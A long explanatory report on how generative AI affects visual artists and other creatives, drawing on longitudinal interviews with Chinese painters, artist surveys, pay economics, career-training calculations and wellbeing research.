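P8 painted game art for a large company. In 2022 he thought AI was fine for amateurs but couldn't manage the composition, mood or consistent story that his studio depended on. By the 2023 interview he had left professional work. In 2025 he said that AI took three minutes to do what had once taken him a month. He used to earn about 7,000 yuan, presumably a month, and said he knew people in the industry who were being offered half that and still had to use AI to make up the difference. His story suggests that somebody who knew the work well could misjudge what AI would soon be able to do. It is weak evidence that AI cost him his job, because the halved offers are second-hand and Meng and colleagues don't explain why he left.

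P2 was generating backgrounds with AI by 2024. In 2025 she could finish three or four concept drawings a day, whereas one a week had once counted as fast at her company. She earned about the same money, and clients asked for more revisions because she was so quick. If she works five days a week, she produces 15 to 20 times as many drawings and earns only 5 to 7% as much for each. That would be a much larger drop than the subtitler's 70% cut described earlier, though the new drawings may well be less finished than the old ones. AI may not be the only cause, since she had also moved from a small company to private clients. Her total income hadn't clearly fallen, so AI hadn't necessarily passed the inflection point for her work.

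P6, who works on games at a large company, uses AI for backgrounds, colour references and sometimes rough layouts, but paints the character's face herself. She said that if AI designed the face, she would feel she was "just approving someone else's work".

P4, a design student, was 19 when the study began and never worked professionally during it. In 2022 he dismissed generated images as "visual gibberish". Three years later he went through composition, colour, line, character design and storytelling, asking himself what he still contributed. He thought AI could already do the first two and wasn't sure about the rest. He said he wasn't even angry and just didn't know where he fitted in. He had no clients to lose, so lost commissions can't explain his distress, though a student may well worry about future ones.

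These four were not typical of the group by any measure. Five of the 14 painters interviewed in 2025 reported lower pay, fewer opportunities or unemployment. Yet the five professionals in the questionnaire comparison, including P2, rated their concern about falling demand at only about 2.5 out of 10. A painter can expect demand to hold up while pay per picture falls, but the gap is also a reason not to rely on the ratings alone.

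The quotations also need some caution, because several painters' answers are worded differently in the two versions of the study. One table in the earlier version marks P8 as lost after 2022, but that version also quotes him in 2025, and its appendix lists him in every year. The earlier version also attributes a 2024 remark about clients expecting AI sketches to P7, who by then was no longer a professional and had no clients listed. The later version attributes a similar remark to P6. These could be two separate remarks, but it is safer to trust the general direction of each painter's story than the exact words.

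### Why the task boundary matters to identity

Identity work is what people do and say to maintain or revise their sense of who they are in their profession. *Identity work in organizations and occupations* quotes a 2002 definition that includes forming, "repairing" and "strengthening" this sense. P6's rule about faces and P8's argument in 2022 that his studio's art was beyond AI are both examples of identity work.

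The painters' accounts suggest how AI's expanding abilities can unsettle someone. A painter notices that AI can produce a background but not a convincing composition. She comes to think of composition as what makes the picture hers, and says so to clients and friends. Then a new model composes well. Her ability is unchanged, but she has lost her reason for calling herself the author and has to find another. If the new reason also depends on something AI can't yet do, she may have to replace it a year later.

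P6 paints faces herself because otherwise the picture wouldn't feel like her own. Her reason holds up better than P8's did because it doesn't depend on AI being bad at faces. P14, a hobbyist, has a similar rule. She sketches by hand, has AI lay down the base colours, then corrects the result and adds the details and final touches herself. A better model wouldn't invalidate either rule, but an employer could overrule P6's by refusing to pay for the time that faces take. P14 has no employer, so her rule is much easier to keep.

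Creators can lose their sense of having a distinctive skill without losing authorship. P4 could still draw every line of a picture and be fully its author, but he no longer believed that years of practice let him do something other people couldn't. Conversely, a highly skilled painter who spends her day approving generated images can keep her distinctive skill but lose authorship, because she didn't paint the images herself, even though she could have.

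Recognition depends on other people, so a painter's private rule may not be enough. Beech, Macintosh and Mcinnes argue in *Identity Work* that people construct their identities through interaction with others. In 2022, P14 asked what her signature would mean if nobody could tell her work from AI's. Later, her four steps reassured her that the drawing was hers, but a viewer sees only the finished picture and may suspect AI even where she used none. Her friends disagreed about what counted as real art. Four of the 14 painters interviewed in 2025 described communities splitting into people who rejected AI and people who embraced it, and P9 had muted three or four group chats because she was tired of both sides.

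Meng and colleagues suggest that painting software could let artists mark a layer as human-only and keep a record of their manual changes. That might help P14 prove what she did, but it wouldn't help P4, who no longer thinks such proof is worth much, or raise P2's pay.

### Librarians, miniaturists and earlier machines

The closest earlier case concerns librarians. In *Defining What We Do — All Over Again*, Nelson and Irwin (2013) studied 22 years of articles in library journals to see how American librarians responded to internet search. They define occupational identity as the overlap between "who we are" and "what we do", so a technology that changes what people do also puts pressure on their sense of who they are.

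University of Oregon's *Researcher* describes four stages in the 199 articles. Librarians first dismissed search engines as a niche product. They then accepted that search engines could handle simple questions but kept the interpretation of results for themselves, which is close to P8's position in 2022. Next they offered their expertise to the search companies, which proceeded without them. Finally they worked on scholarly search tools and came to see themselves as people who guide readers to useful material, and no longer as the people with the best answer. Nelson and Irwin call the slow start a "paradox of expertise", because librarians saw themselves as masters of information and still failed to innovate with search.

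This is good evidence that an occupation can rebuild its identity around a technology it first belittled. It is weaker evidence that individual members do well, because librarians who had left the profession were unlikely to be writing in its journals. Librarians also had far more time to adapt than the painters, who went from dismissing AI to using it routinely in about two years. And salaried librarians don't lose a fee when a reader finds an answer without their help.

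Photography is the more popular comparison, but its effect on painters is poorly documented. Woodbridge and O'Hare give the standard account, in which photography wiped out the painters of portrait miniatures after 1839 and freed other painters from copying what they saw. The photography historian Hans Rooseboom is sceptical. Menick, in *an air of vengeance*, quotes him as finding "barely any hard figures at all" on portrait painters' numbers and earnings, and reports that Dutch miniature painting was declining before photography. According to PetaPixel's *If AI is Killing Photography, Does That Mean Photography Killed Painting?* (2022), Rooseboom found only one report of a painter whom photography had helped make poor, and it listed his marriage and many children ahead of photography as causes. The lack of reports doesn't prove that painters were safe, since a miniaturist who gave up may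 have left no record.

Menick cites the historian Aaron Scharf on miniaturists who had become photographers by 1841 and others who coloured photographs by hand. *Creative Destruction and the Photography Revolution*, in Fine Books Magazine, claims that most portrait painters ended up as colourists, but gives no figures. Colourists added colour to an image the camera had drawn, whereas P14 draws by hand and leaves the base colours to AI. Neither drawing nor colouring is inherently the human part of a picture, so artists' claims to authorship have to adapt to whichever task the machine does.

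Photography also changed how people judged painters. *Modern Miniature Painting*, an article in an early twentieth-century art magazine, complains that photographs had taught the public to expect "obvious realism" from a miniature. Taste can also swing back, as it did in the 1890s, when miniatures returned to fashion. Menick suggests that they had become a novelty once photographs were everywhere. Six of the 14 Chinese painters interviewed in 2025 were already tired of AI's polish and sameness. But the revival of miniatures came half a century after photography's invention, too late to help a painter who had lost her sitters in the 1840s.

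### Which findings might apply elsewhere

Seventeen volunteers can't represent painters in China or elsewhere, and the people who dropped out may have differed from those who stayed. Of the 11 original professionals, seven were still working as professionals in 2025, two had left professional work and two had left the study. If the two who left the study did so because they had given up painting, the later ratings look too favourable. The share who reported lower pay or less work, five of 14, also can't be used as an estimate for the whole profession.

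The Chinese setting probably affected the study's results on pay more than its other results. Much commercial illustration in China is for mobile games, online novels, web comics and short animations, and studios treat speed as a measure of business performance. An employer who already counts pictures per week will quickly notice that AI raises the number. P2's experience is a poor guide to how fast fees might fall for a British illustrator who is paid by the cover and whose publisher may never know how long each one took.

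The interviews may also exaggerate how much painters think about identity. Alvesson, in *Organizational Psychology*, argues that many people don't necessarily engage with their identities most of the time, and that some jobs and situations prompt them to do so more than others. The yearly interviews were one such situation, because they included questions about whether AI could ever replace emotional expression and whether the painter felt anxious about its rise. Painters who answer these questions five years in a row may develop a more elaborate view of themselves than painters who aren't interviewed.

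The speed at which opinions changed is more likely to hold elsewhere. A survey of this group would have found almost total rejection in 2022 and enthusiasm in 2024, so any single survey of artists' attitudes from those years should be read with its date in mind. Claims that depend on AI's weaknesses also seem likely to be fragile in other groups, since librarians made the same kind of claim about search engines, and some of the American writers who lost blind comparisons to AI had to reconsider what was distinctively theirs. How people rebuild such a claim probably varies much more, because even in this small group P6 and P14 had found a rule they could live with and P4 had not.

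## Artists who use AI and artists who refuse it

Most of the Chinese painters went from despising AI to using it regularly within about two years. Two studies from the winter of 2025–26 give opposite impressions of whether artists elsewhere have done the same. In one, 97% of creative professionals said AI saved them time, while in the other, 99% of visual artists disliked it and 85% never used it at work. The two research teams reached very different people and asked them different questions.

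### How each study found its artists

Anthropic (2025) had its model Claude interview 125 creative professionals for 10 to 15 minutes each. Nearly half were writers and 21% were visual artists. Participants reported saving time with AI, and one web content writer said they had gone from 2,000 polished words a day to well over 5,000. Sixty-eight percent said AI had raised the quality of their work, and 70% mentioned trying to manage what their peers thought of them for using it.

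Jiang, Taylor and Agnew (2026) surveyed 378 visual artists between October 2025 and January 2026 for *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace*. Of those surveyed, 54% thought generative AI had reduced their income, 75% said it had made their job or clientele less secure, and 90% said it had reduced their opportunities to earn.

Anthropic recruited interviewees through crowdworker platforms, where people do small online jobs for pay, although every interviewee had another main occupation. People who look for work there are probably more comfortable with new software than the average artist. A chatbot also conducted the interviews, so an artist who refuses to use AI would have had to talk to one to take part.

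Jiang is a professional illustrator who had already published research on the harm AI art does to artists. Of the 378 respondents, 343 came through online communities and Jiang's own social network. The researchers asked these respondents for a portfolio or similar evidence, which kept out impostors but couldn't make the sample representative. They acknowledge that presenting the survey as a study of AI's impact on the workplace may have attracted people with strong negative views.

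Differences in how surveys recruit artists could alone produce a gap this large. Suppose that half of 1,000 artists use AI. If a survey reaches 10% of the users and 1% of the refusers, it gets 50 users and 5 refusers, so 91% of its respondents use AI. If the rates are reversed, 9% do.

Profession probably matters less. A sample with many writers should be more favourable to AI, since a novelist may use it for research while an illustrator sees it as competition. But the visual artists in Anthropic's sample, about 26 people, also reported high satisfaction with AI, along with a good deal of worry.

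The two studies also asked different questions. Anthropic wanted to know how creatives "currently integrate AI into their creative processes", which assumes that they do. Its figure on time saved covers only a person's own use of AI, whereas Jiang and colleagues asked how AI affects careers, which includes the effects of clients and competitors using it. A photographer who edits faster with AI but has lost two clients to it could truthfully give the typical answer in both studies.

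Other surveys differ on how many artists use AI. *Is AI creating a divide among creatives?* (Foley, 2026) reports a survey in which over half did. Dezeen reports a figure of 94% from a survey of 500 creative professionals by the research group DIGIT Lab. *Creatives use AI daily, but few are earning more from it* (May, 2026) gives 87% for 1,033 creatives surveyed by Envato, which sells stock assets and AI tools. The article is marked as sponsored.

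A better estimate would need a sample like the one in the *National Survey of Artists*. The American research organisation NORC designed that survey to represent working artists across the United States, including those whom federal labour surveys miss because their art doesn't fit the usual definition of a job.

### What users and refusers have in common

All 125 creatives in Anthropic's interviews wanted to remain in control of their work, though many admitted that they sometimes weren't. One artist described the work as "60% AI, 40% my ideas", and a musician hated to admit that a plugin had most of the control. *Co-Designing Collaborative Generative AI Tools for Freelancers* (Imteyaz, Muller and colleagues, 2026) found a similar wish among 27 freelancers in 2024, who wanted AI as an "auxiliary" under human direction. Refusing AI altogether is a stricter way to keep control.

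Users also know that AI takes work from other people. A creative director told Anthropic about no longer hiring a product photographer who had charged $2,000 a day, and called this "another creative's loss". A voice actor said some kinds of voice work, such as industrial narration, had essentially disappeared. In Jiang and colleagues' survey, 80% believed they were competing with generative AI.

Many artists in both camps object to how companies train their models. Adobe (2026) describes 41% of the creatives it surveyed as a "pragmatic middle" who are open to AI but not fully convinced. Within this group, 86% said AI had been positive for their work, yet 92% opposed training on artists' work without consent. In an earlier survey of 459 artists, *Foregrounding Artist Opinions* (2024), about half said they didn't need compensation but cared about who profited from their art.

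People may even use AI because they think it threatens them. For *Using the Tool That Replaces You*, Hasan (2026) interviewed 30 Bangladeshi freelancers between May and August 2025. They sold design, software, marketing and writing on platforms such as Upwork and Fiverr, and 25 were students. Of the 21 who used generative AI, 13 said it was replacing freelance work, as did 3 of the 9 who didn't use it. The sample is too small to show that users are more pessimistic than non-users, but it doesn't support the idea that only people who refuse AI worry about it.

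Eleven of the sixteen thought that AI was mainly replacing somebody else, such as beginners, people who did basic tasks or people in another field. One web developer said that AI had been very bad for graphic design and content writing but that web work was still in high demand. But Demirci and colleagues had found that job posts fell after ChatGPT's release, including those for web development.

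### Pressure from employers, clients and peers

About a third of Jiang and colleagues' respondents had bosses or clients who encouraged AI, about a third had bosses or clients who discouraged it, and the rest reported neither. Encouragement came mostly from employers. One artist's former boss told staff that anyone who wanted a future in the company had to embrace AI, although every department using it had found that it did some things much worse. Discouragement came mostly from freelancers' clients, who worried about copyright, quality and their own reputations.

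The same artist can have some clients who forbid AI and others who tolerate it. One illustrator said that publishing clients strictly enforced a ban, while advertising clients were more relaxed. Another said that art directors would immediately blacklist an illustrator caught with AI art. Anthropic's interviews show a milder form of this fear in, for example, a map artist who didn't want the stigma of AI attached to the business.

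Artists who refuse AI can still face pressure to work faster. A third of Jiang and colleagues' respondents said that clients or employers now expected faster delivery. Since 85% never used generative AI, at least 18% of the sample must have faced this expectation without using it. According to Adobe's *Creatives say AI is helping them meet growing demand for content* (2026), nearly three in four users feared that bosses and clients would demand more than they could produce even with AI.

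Clients elsewhere seem much less hostile to AI than art directors do. *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (Hwang, Wong and colleagues, 2026) surveyed clients who hired all kinds of freelancers and found that 81% encouraged at least some use of AI, while 14% discouraged it entirely. That average includes people buying spreadsheets and data analysis, so it is weak evidence of how publishers who hire illustrators feel about AI.

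### False accusations and proof of authorship

Artists who never use AI can still lose work if people think they do, and viewers often misjudge whether an image was made with AI. *But Can You Draw It Live?* (Shen, Carrera and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which 12,500 people correctly distinguished AI images from other images only about 62% of the time.

If 10 of 100 artists secretly use AI and viewers judge both groups correctly 62% of the time, viewers will suspect about 6 of the 10 who use it and 34 of the 90 who don't, so about 85% of their suspicions will be wrong. The real share of accusations that are false is probably lower, since most people keep a mild suspicion to themselves and experienced artists may judge better than the average viewer.

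Shen and colleagues studied how a Chinese community that commissions anime-style characters tries to settle disputes over whether an artist used AI. The accuser challenges the artist to an "AI duidu", a livestreamed drawing bet. Both usually put up money, commonly two to three times the price of a commission, and an intermediary holds it. The accuser often chooses the subject and reveals it only when the stream begins, so that the artist has no time to generate a picture. Recognised artists and experienced buyers then compare the new drawing with the disputed one and vote on whether AI made the disputed one. In one case, 157 of 202 voters decided against the artist.

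The bet tests whether somebody can draw, not whether they used AI to make the disputed picture. A skilled artist may have generated it to save time, and an honest one may draw badly with five hundred people watching. Viewers of one stream remarked on how nervous the artist seemed. Yet refusing to take part looks like a confession. Volunteering evidence can also backfire. One accuser dismissed an artist's proof video because it started with clean line work and showed no draft.

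The 17 people whom Shen and colleagues interviewed had taken part in bets 20 times. The accuser won ten, eight were cancelled and two were still in progress. None had ended in the artist's favour. These results can't be used to estimate how often artists clear their names, because eleven of the interviewees had been accusers and only three had been accused. One of the three later reported cyberbullying to the police. Another learned only after losing that finishing the picture by hand was not enough to win.

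Some artists prepare in advance to defend themselves against accusations of using AI. One of Jiang and colleagues' respondents now records the making of most pieces, after seeing other artists falsely accused. Recording can't protect earlier work, and artists aren't paid for the extra effort. Content Credentials, a system Adobe backs, attaches a record of a file's origin and edits to the file. eWeek's *Adobe Says 87% of Creators See AI Driving Growth* calls this useful but not a "magic truth machine". Even a complete history of brushstrokes wouldn't reveal that the artist was copying a generated picture from a second screen, so some of the Chinese bets require another camera on the artist's desk.

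### Using AI without telling the client

In Envato's November 2026 survey, 87% of respondents used AI, and more than half of those had used it on key client work without telling the client. That is more than 43% of the whole sample. Envato benefits if AI seems normal among professionals, and the question doesn't distinguish people who did this once from people who do it every week. But the previous year's survey, described in Creative Bloq's *Gen Z is all-in on AI art*, also put undisclosed use at about half. Respondents worried about their rates, and six in ten said clients assumed that AI made work quicker and cheaper.

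The book cover example shows what artists could lose by telling clients they use AI. If AI saves the illustrator 6 of her 30 hours and the fee stays at £500, she earns £20.83 an hour instead of £16.67. If she tells the publisher and it cuts the fee by a fifth as well, to £400, she is back to £16.67. She therefore earns £100 more per cover by not telling the publisher, as long as it doesn't find out and stop hiring her.

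Some freelancers who don't tell clients they use AI aren't trying to deceive them. Hwang and colleagues found that freelancers most commonly disclosed AI use only when a client asked. Nearly two-thirds believed that clients could spot it most of the time, and one took a client's silence as consent. Clients were much less sure, rating their ability to recognise AI at 3.1 out of 5 on average, and they preferred freelancers to tell them without being asked.

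*The Fabricated Front* (Van Nuenen, Sachdeva and Chopra, 2026) reanalysed the transcripts of Anthropic's interviews, including 1,000 with people from other occupations, using a language model to look for signs that AI had hidden how much work went into a piece. The model found such signs in 58.4% of the interviews with creatives, 38.4% of those with the general workforce and 15.2% of those with scientists. The count includes activities that could hide effort but didn't necessarily do so, so it doesn't mean that 58.4% of creatives admitted misleading anyone.

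The transcripts also show that clients don't always want openness. A technical writer's clients all wanted AI used in the process but insisted that detection software shouldn't flag it. In another interview, the owner of a small handyman business described realising that a graphic designer was "just using AI". Instead of confronting her, the owner began writing her instructions as if for a chatbot, and wondered about using AI directly instead of hiring her.

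### When refusal can work

The best evidence for refusing AI comes from artists whose buyers care how a picture was made. One illustrator and printmaker told Jiang and colleagues that the spread of AI images had "just brought me more customers". An illustrator and comics artist had built up a clientele partly by refusing to use AI. Artists who sell at conventions reported that most of these events ban AI work from their artist areas, so artists who refuse AI don't have to compete with generated prints there. In the Chinese commission community, buyers pay more for work they believe a person made.

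There is less evidence outside these niches. The Next Web's *97% of marketers use AI daily* reports that 78% of consumers prefer human-made adverts. Stating that preference costs them nothing, so it is a poor guide to what anyone will pay. Consumers also don't commission adverts, and 99% of the marketing leaders in the same research planned to spend more on AI.

An illustrator who refuses AI can calculate the premium she needs to earn as much per hour as those who use it. If AI cuts a cover from 30 hours to 24 and competition brings the usual fee down to £400, illustrators who use it earn £16.67 an hour, and she has to charge £500, or 25% more, to match them. If AI later cuts the job to 10 hours and fees fall in proportion, she has to charge three times the usual fee. The premium grows each time the tools save more work, so she eventually needs clients who want something different from what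 AI users sell. The price difference between human and generated novels, about 8% a copy, is far smaller than either premium.

Many artists who refuse to use AI still believe it has lowered their income. In Jiang and colleagues' sample, 85% had never used generative AI, and more than half of the sample believed it had reduced what they earned. This doesn't show that refusing caused the loss, since a client who generates a poster doesn't hire an artist who uses AI either. One designer was living on a single freelance contract for work so specialised that it was hard to replace, and put this down to luck.

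Salaried artists have less choice than freelancers. A freelance illustrator can turn down an advertising agency that expects her to use AI and keep working for a publisher, but an animator whose studio makes AI nearly mandatory risks her whole income by refusing. Refusing can still be worth it to her for reasons other than money, as it was for one artist who gave up Midjourney after learning that the company had used artists' work without permission. Having no choice may also partly explain why creatives use AI tools they don't trust, as Creative Boom's *The state of the creative industry 2026* (2026) found.

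### Whether adoption pays

Using AI saves many people time. A photographer told Anthropic that AI had cut turnaround from 12 weeks to about 3. Adobe found that 46% of creatives had seen job opportunities rise, while 30% had seen them fall. Adobe sells AI tools, and more opportunities don't necessarily mean more income, but the result is some evidence that many users aren't short of work.

In Envato's survey, only one in four respondents reported any financial benefit, even though 58% used AI every day. This finding deserves more weight than Envato's adoption figures, because a company that sells AI tools has no reason to understate their financial benefit. The web content writer's case shows how saving time can fail to raise income. A writer who charges by the word and goes from 2,000 to 5,000 words a day earns more only if clients want the extra words and the rate falls by less than 60%.

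One freelancer Hasan interviewed said his circle had an informal rule against designing a logo for less than $5, but people now did it for $1 to $3. He blamed first the inexperienced freelancers who underbid, then AI and template services such as Canva. Another said that clients offered her less because "I can do this with AI, too". Even a client who is wrong about what AI can do can get a lower price this way if the freelancer needs the job enough to accept.

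Hasan calls this the "adoption bind": each freelancer adopts AI to keep up, while the same tools in the hands of competitors and clients push down the price. The book cover figures show how that can happen. Here the fee drops from £500 to £400 once other illustrators use AI:

| Her hourly pay | Others don't use AI | Others use AI |
|---|---|---|
| She doesn't use AI (30 hours) | £16.67 | £13.33 |
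| She uses AI (24 hours) | £20.83 | £16.67 |

The artist earns more with AI than without it, whatever the others do. But once everyone has adopted it, she earns exactly what she did before anyone used it, and she needs a quarter more commissions to fill her time and keep her income. Because the early adopter's gain is temporary, users' answers to a survey about whether AI has helped them will depend on how many of their competitors also use it.

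The table leaves out clients who punish AI use and buyers who pay extra for work without it, so it describes the market for cheap logos better than the market for book covers. It is also only a possible explanation. None of the 30 freelancers said their own use of AI had lowered their prices, only three described price pressure directly, and Hasan presents the bind as something for others to test.

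None of these studies follows similar artists who made different choices about AI, so they can't show how much using or refusing it changes an artist's income. The comparison would be difficult even with good data, because in the survey Foley reports, adoption was higher among creatives who could "afford to take the risk". If people with more secure incomes adopt first, users will earn more than refusers even if the tools haven't raised their pay.

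## Planning a career without knowing which tasks will remain

An artist who adopts or refuses AI can change her mind next month, but training is harder to undo. If an illustrator spends her savings learning a technique and AI takes it over a year later, she cannot get the money back. Whether she should train now depends on how likely that is and how soon she will know more.

### What waiting a year is worth

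Suppose that a course costs £10,000. The technique adds £4,000 a year to her income for the next five years if clients still need a person for the task, and nothing if AI takes it. The odds are even, and she will know the answer in a year. (All these figures are invented.)

If she trains now and people keep doing the task, she earns an extra £4,000 a year for five years, which leaves her £10,000 ahead after the fee. If they don't, she loses the £10,000 fee. Each outcome is equally likely, so training now is worth £0 on average. If she waits a year, she pays for the course only if people still do the task. She has then missed a year of extra income, so the course brings in £16,000 and leaves her £6,000 ahead. That happens half the time, so waiting is worth £3,000 on average.

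Economists call this £3,000 advantage option value, the value of being able to decide later with better information. Waiting costs her £4,000 if the news is good and saves her £10,000 if it is bad.

If p is the probability that the task remains human work, training now is worth an average of 20,000p − 10,000 pounds to her, and waiting is worth 6,000p. Training now is therefore the better choice only if p is above about 71%. At 60%, it would make her £2,000 on average, while waiting would make her £3,600.

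She may also be able to split the course. Suppose the first module costs £2,000 and earns her £2,000 in the first year if people still do the task. She would then pay the other £8,000 only after learning that they do.

| Choice | Task stays human | AI takes the task | Average at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train now | +£10,000 | −£10,000 | £0 |
| Wait a year | +£6,000 | £0 | +£3,000 |
| First module now, the rest in a year | +£8,000 | −£2,000 | +£3,000 |

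The split course is worth as much as waiting, and she gets a year's practice.

The least realistic assumption is that she will know the answer in a year. Suppose she will have only an opinion, which is right 70% of the time. If that opinion is favourable, the course is worth £1,200 on average (70% of £16,000, minus £10,000). It will be favourable half the time, so waiting is worth only £600. If her opinion is right less than 62.5% of the time, waiting is worth nothing, because even a favourable opinion wouldn't justify the fee.

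The answer can also change after the illustrator has acted on it. One of the Chinese painters thought in 2022 that AI could not do his studio's work, but within a few years it could. If she trains after a reassuring first year and AI takes over the task two years later, she will have earned £8,000 from a course that cost £10,000.

### Lost practice and lost teachers

The calculation leaves out losses caused by waiting. An illustrator who takes an office job for the year may draw less well by the end of it. If the technique then adds £3,000 a year instead of £4,000, the value of waiting falls from £3,000 to £1,000.

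The example also treats the £4,000 as fixed, but it depends on what other illustrators do. If most of them wait, the few who train may be able to charge more. But if nearly all of them wait, the course may close for lack of students, and clients who would have paid for the technique may try AI because they can't find anyone to hire. The skill could then disappear even if each illustrator had a sensible reason to wait.

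Katell and colleagues report a similar worry from earlier research, that poor prospects could discourage people from learning traditional skills. Beginners could also have less to learn from if experienced artists stop showing their work online for fear that companies will train AI on it. These are predictions, but some Quebec translators have already become unwilling to supervise students because of AI.

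An average also doesn't show how much a loss would hurt. The fee is most of what the median British visual artist earns from self-employment in a year. Someone with a salaried partner can risk that amount at even odds more easily than someone who couldn't pay her rent if she lost.

### Odds nobody can state

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can work out the odds, from uncertainty, where they can't. An insurer can estimate the chance that a studio will burn down because it has records of thousands of studios. Nobody has comparable records of how often AI models take over a drawing technique. When the illustrator puts the odds at 50%, she may only mean that she has no idea. Expert forecasts about creative work have been too inaccurate to help her much.

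She can still use the calculation by asking only whether she is confident that the chance is above 71%. If she thinks it could be anywhere from 30% to 70%, waiting is better than training now. But this assumes that the next year will bring reliable news, and she can't put odds on that either. That uncertainty favors first steps that take little time or money, and skills that are useful for several tasks. Practice in drawing figures, for example, keeps some of its value even if AI takes over one style of finished art.

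### Specialising and spreading the risk

Novelists face the same problem over a longer period, since a book can take years. In a survey of 258 published British novelists in early 2025, 51% said AI was likely to replace their work entirely, according to the University of Cambridge's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work*. In the same survey, 39% said they had already lost income to AI, and 85% expected it to reduce their future income.

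The 51% figure is better evidence of how threatened novelists feel than of what will happen to them. Novelists know what readers want but have no special knowledge of how quickly AI will improve, and worried novelists had more reason to take part in the survey.

The survey also covered 74 agents and publishing staff. Of all the respondents, 66% considered romance authors "extremely threatened", 61% said the same of thriller writers and 60% of crime writers. A romance novelist could move to another genre, but her readers may not follow. Some respondents expected a boom in experimental fiction, as writers try to prove that they are human. Specialising in it could work for a few novelists, but it has far fewer readers than romance.

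Having several sources of income protects a writer only if AI doesn't threaten them all at once. Clementine Collett, who ran the survey, says most authors can't live on their novels and rely on work such as copywriting and translation, which is "rapidly drying up" because of AI. Suppose a novelist has two sources of income, each with a 50% chance of disappearing. She has a 25% chance of losing both if the risks are independent, but a 50% chance if the same language model would take over both kinds of work.

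Illustrators have traditionally spread their risk across clients. In a comment under The Daily Cartoonist's article on the State of Illustration survey, the American illustrator Bob Staake describes a 50-year career in magazines, greeting cards, packaging, animation and books. When one market was slow, another was usually busy. He now has no idea what to tell art graduates who ask for advice. Working across markets protected him from a slump in any one of them, but an image generator can compete in all of them at once.

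The same survey of 1,500 illustrators found that more of them now take work outside the field. A job in a school doesn't depend on what image generators can do, so it offers better protection than a second kind of illustration. But it takes up hours she could have spent practising. Darren Di Lieto, the survey's author, still sees strong demand in children's publishing and recommends looking at what works for other artists, including selling prints online and at conventions.

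### Leaving and entering

In Creative Boom's 2026 survey of 882 creative professionals, 38% were considering a job change, compared with 7.5%, or about 66 people, who planned to leave the industry. These figures reflect intentions rather than actual moves, and people who had already left the industry were unlikely to answer.

Adobe estimates that 12 million American adults are training to move into professional creative work within two years, about three times the current number of creative professionals and students of creative subjects combined. The estimate comes from a study of 3,300 people hoping to enter the field in eleven countries, and "training" could include anything from a degree to a few online tutorials. Adobe sells software to beginners, so it benefits if creative work looks like a popular career.

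Most entrants probably won't make a living from it, but if one in ten did, they would add 1.2 million people to a group of about 4 million professionals and students. As in the model of translators and web developers, newcomers can cancel out what existing freelancers gain from working faster.

The American entrants also face different risks from a working illustrator. About 93% of them come from jobs outside creative work, most often engineering, architecture, accounting or finance. An accountant who studies animation in the evenings still has her salary if AI takes over the tasks she is learning. Because 56% of entrants have no formal creative education, art-school applications would be a poor measure of how many people are trying to enter creative work.

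Seventy-seven percent of respondents consider generative AI extremely or very important to their future creative careers, but only 15% of the creative job postings that Adobe collected in April 2026 explicitly asked for AI skills. The share was 18% among medium-sized and large companies and 8% among small businesses and people working alone. These figures don't support the idea that nobody gets hired without AI skills, although postings may leave out skills that employers take for granted. Adobe itself warns that people entering the field may mistake fluency with AI for skill in the craft.

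Beginners may find it harder to get a first job than to get training. Young people have been getting fewer new jobs in occupations exposed to AI, and novices have been getting fewer openings on one freelance platform. Neither finding is specific to the creative professions. But beginners usually learn to judge a finished picture by making many simple ones, and clients can most easily give those simple commissions to AI.

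### The threat of losing work and the loss itself

Job insecurity is the threat of losing either all of one's work or the parts one values. An animator who expects to be laid off feels it, and so does a painter who expects to keep her job but spend her days correcting AI-generated faces. Freelancers can feel it too, even though they have no single job to lose.

Research on other workers suggests that this threat can be about as bad for mental health as unemployment. In 2016 Tae Jun Kim and Olaf von dem Knesebeck combined studies that followed people over time and found that the odds of later depressive symptoms were about 29% higher for people with insecure jobs and about 19% higher for unemployed people. If 20 in 100 people would otherwise develop symptoms, about 24 in 100 with insecure jobs and 23 in 100 without work would. The margins of error overlap, so the threat isn't necessarily worse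 than the loss. People who are already low may also see more threats, which would make insecurity look more harmful than it is.

These studies didn't concern AI. In one of the better attempts to measure AI's effect, Osea Giuntella, Johannes König and Luca Stella used German survey data from 2000 to 2020 to compare workers in more and less exposed occupations. They found no significant effect on anxiety or depression. In the 2023 version of their paper, exposed workers had become less satisfied and more worried about their jobs, but this result was weaker in the version published in 2025. The data end before image generators and ChatGPT reached the public, so they can't show how an illustrator felt in 2026.

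There is no good causal evidence on whether generative AI has harmed creative workers' mental health. Surveys of creatives show a great deal of distress, but none can separate the effects of AI from those of low pay and a weak economy.

### What creatives report about their wellbeing

In Creative Boom's survey of creatives, 69% had experienced burnout in the past year, with rates of 77% among those in mid-career and 59% among founders and studio leaders. Half felt less financially secure than a year earlier, while 18% felt more secure. Creative Boom blames AI for some of the pressure on freelancers' rates, but burnout figures from a single year don't show that AI increased burnout. Asked what would improve their working lives, 57.5% of respondents chose networking and community, 53% mentorship and 31% new tools.

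In the State of Illustration survey, which covers several years, illustrators reported more anxiety and other mental health problems in 2024 than during the pandemic. Di Lieto attributes this to illustrators finding it harder to earn as much as before. AI could have contributed to that difficulty, but the survey's results would look much the same if publishers had simply cut their budgets.

In Katell and colleagues' 2024 survey of 283 British creative workers, 68% said AI had reduced their job security, rising to 86% in translation and 82% in performing arts. One workshop participant had become "quite paranoid and fearful" about how long her career would last.

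For every aspect of work in that survey, more people expected harm than had experienced it. For example, 49% said AI had already made their work less meaningful, while 68% expected it to. Respondents aged 18 to 30 were the most likely to say AI had harmed their wellbeing at work, but also the most likely to say it had made their work more meaningful. Both results are uncertain because there were only about 33 respondents in that age group.

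People who use AI are more positive, but freelance creatives who use it are less so than other independent workers. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports that 23% of freelance creatives described economic benefits they had already experienced or seen, and 17% described precarity. Among independent workers generally, including entrepreneurs and people with side projects, 47% reported real economic gains. All respondents were active Claude users, so the survey leaves out most people who refuse AI. Anthropic says the benefits and precarity nearly cancel out for freelance creatives, but it counted people rather than measuring how much each gained or lost, and losing one client can outweigh saving several hours.

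### Ireland's trial of a basic income for artists

Ireland has tested how a secure income affects artists. The trial can show how much of artists' distress depends on money. It didn't test the effects of AI, because artists who received the money and those who didn't had the same tools and faced the same market.

In 2022 the Irish government chose 2,000 of 8,206 eligible artists and creative arts workers at random and paid them €325 a week. A control group of 997 received only €650 a year for completing two surveys. Feldkircher and O’Donnell (2024), in *Basic Income for the Arts Impact Assessment (First year)*, acknowledge that the groups weren't perfectly comparable. Only 27 people turned down the payment, but 408 turned down a place in the control group.

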